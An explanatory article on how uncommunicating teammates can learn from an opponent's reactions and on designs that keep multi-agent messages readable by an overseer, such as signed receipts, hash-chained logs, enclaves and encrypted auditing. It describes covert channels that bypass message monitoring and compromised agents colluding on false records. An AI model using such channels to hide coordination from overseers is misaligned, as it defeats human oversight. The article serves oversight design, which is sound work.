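An opponent who watches a team may also reveal something about it. The preprint *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy* (Falco, 2026) considers teammates who can't communicate but can all see how their opponent reacts to them. Suppose each teammate knows the result of one coin toss, and all of them need to know whether the total number of heads is odd. If they could communicate, they could each broadcast one bit. But if the opponent knows the answer and its visible behaviour depends on that answer, the behaviour reveals it to all of them with a single bit.

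The opponent would rather mislead them, but this may interfere with its own goal. In one of Falco's examples, an observer sees a coin and reports the result to three people, who each try to guess it. The observer earns 6 points for a true report and loses 5 for each person who guesses correctly.

| People who have committed to follow the report | Observer's net gain from telling the truth instead of lying |
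|---|---|
| 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| 2 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| 3 | 6 − 15 = −9 |

If only one person follows the report, the observer does best to tell the truth. That person is always right and the other two are right half the time, which gives two correct guesses on average, compared with 1.5 if everyone ignores the report. If two or three people follow it, the observer lies. The team therefore gets useful information by promising in advance that only one person will follow the report.

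In a pursuit game, two hunters who can't communicate earn 0.469 on average by reading their prey's movements. They would earn 0.25 without this signal and 0.5 if they could communicate. These results are theoretical and assume the prey knows the hunters' strategy. Falco hasn't tested the applications, such as silent robots, on real data. An AI model wrote the proofs under his direction.

A designer who wants private information to pass only through messages also needs to check whether it can pass through the opponent's movements. If robot 1's position changes how the opponent moves, and robot 2 can see the opponent, robot 2 can learn about robot 1 without a message. An overseer would need a record of the opponent's behaviour to notice this.

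### Encryption with a record for the overseer

A designer can hide messages from an opponent but let an overseer read them by having each robot encrypt two copies of every message, one for its teammate and one for the overseer. But a faulty or compromised robot could put different text in each copy.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) avoids relying on the sender's record. When an AI agent calls an outside service, such as a bank, the service signs a receipt of what the agent did, encrypts it with the public key of the agent's owner, and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds the receipts, checks their signatures and decrypts them. The company that operates the agent can't read the receipts because it never has the owner's private key, and it can't forge the service's signature.

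In a robot team, robot 2 could sign receipts for robot 1's messages in the same way. This would expose a dishonest sender, but not two compromised robots that agree on a false record. An outside service that signed the receipts would be less likely to collude. A public log may show an opponent when the robots communicate, even if the opponent can't read the entries. Publishing at fixed times, with empty entries when there is nothing to report, would hide the timing but make the overseer wait longer for new entries.

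The record also has to stay intact. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes logs that use hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. But whoever controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent one. A hash chain also can't reveal a message that nobody logged.

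Other designs protect the messages from the people who run or check the system. *AI Identity* (2026) describes secure hardware enclaves, which keep data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) addresses the risk that outside auditors will see private tasks and histories while checking whether an agent's next action is safe. In its system, SealCall, the auditor calculates on encrypted data and the user's side interprets the result. The auditor can help stop a dangerous action, but because it can't read the text, it can't explain how the agents coordinated.

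| Arrangement | Who can't read the messages | Whom or what the designer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sender encrypts a copy for the overseer | The opponent | The sender to file the same text that it sent |
| Receiver signs and encrypts a receipt | The opponent and the agent's operator | The receiver, and the registry that shows whose signature is whose |
| Secure hardware enclave | Also the machine's owner | The hardware maker and the program inside the enclave |
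| Auditor works on encrypted data | The auditor | The software that prepares the data, keeps the keys separate and blocks unsafe actions |

Someone also has to decide who counts as an overseer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that authorised parties be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) responsible for keeping their records consistent. If that operator can also read the records, the team must trust it too. Teams that span several organisations also have to agree on a format for the records, since *AI Identity* found no audit standard in broad use.

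Any design that gives an overseer a key carries the risk that an opponent will steal it. If every message uses the same overseer key, one theft exposes the whole archive. Changing the key regularly and deleting old ones limits the damage, but the overseer then has to read messages before their key is deleted or store them again under another key. Splitting the key between several people, so that no one can use it alone, makes theft harder but slows down an overseer who needs to read a message while the robots are still acting on it.
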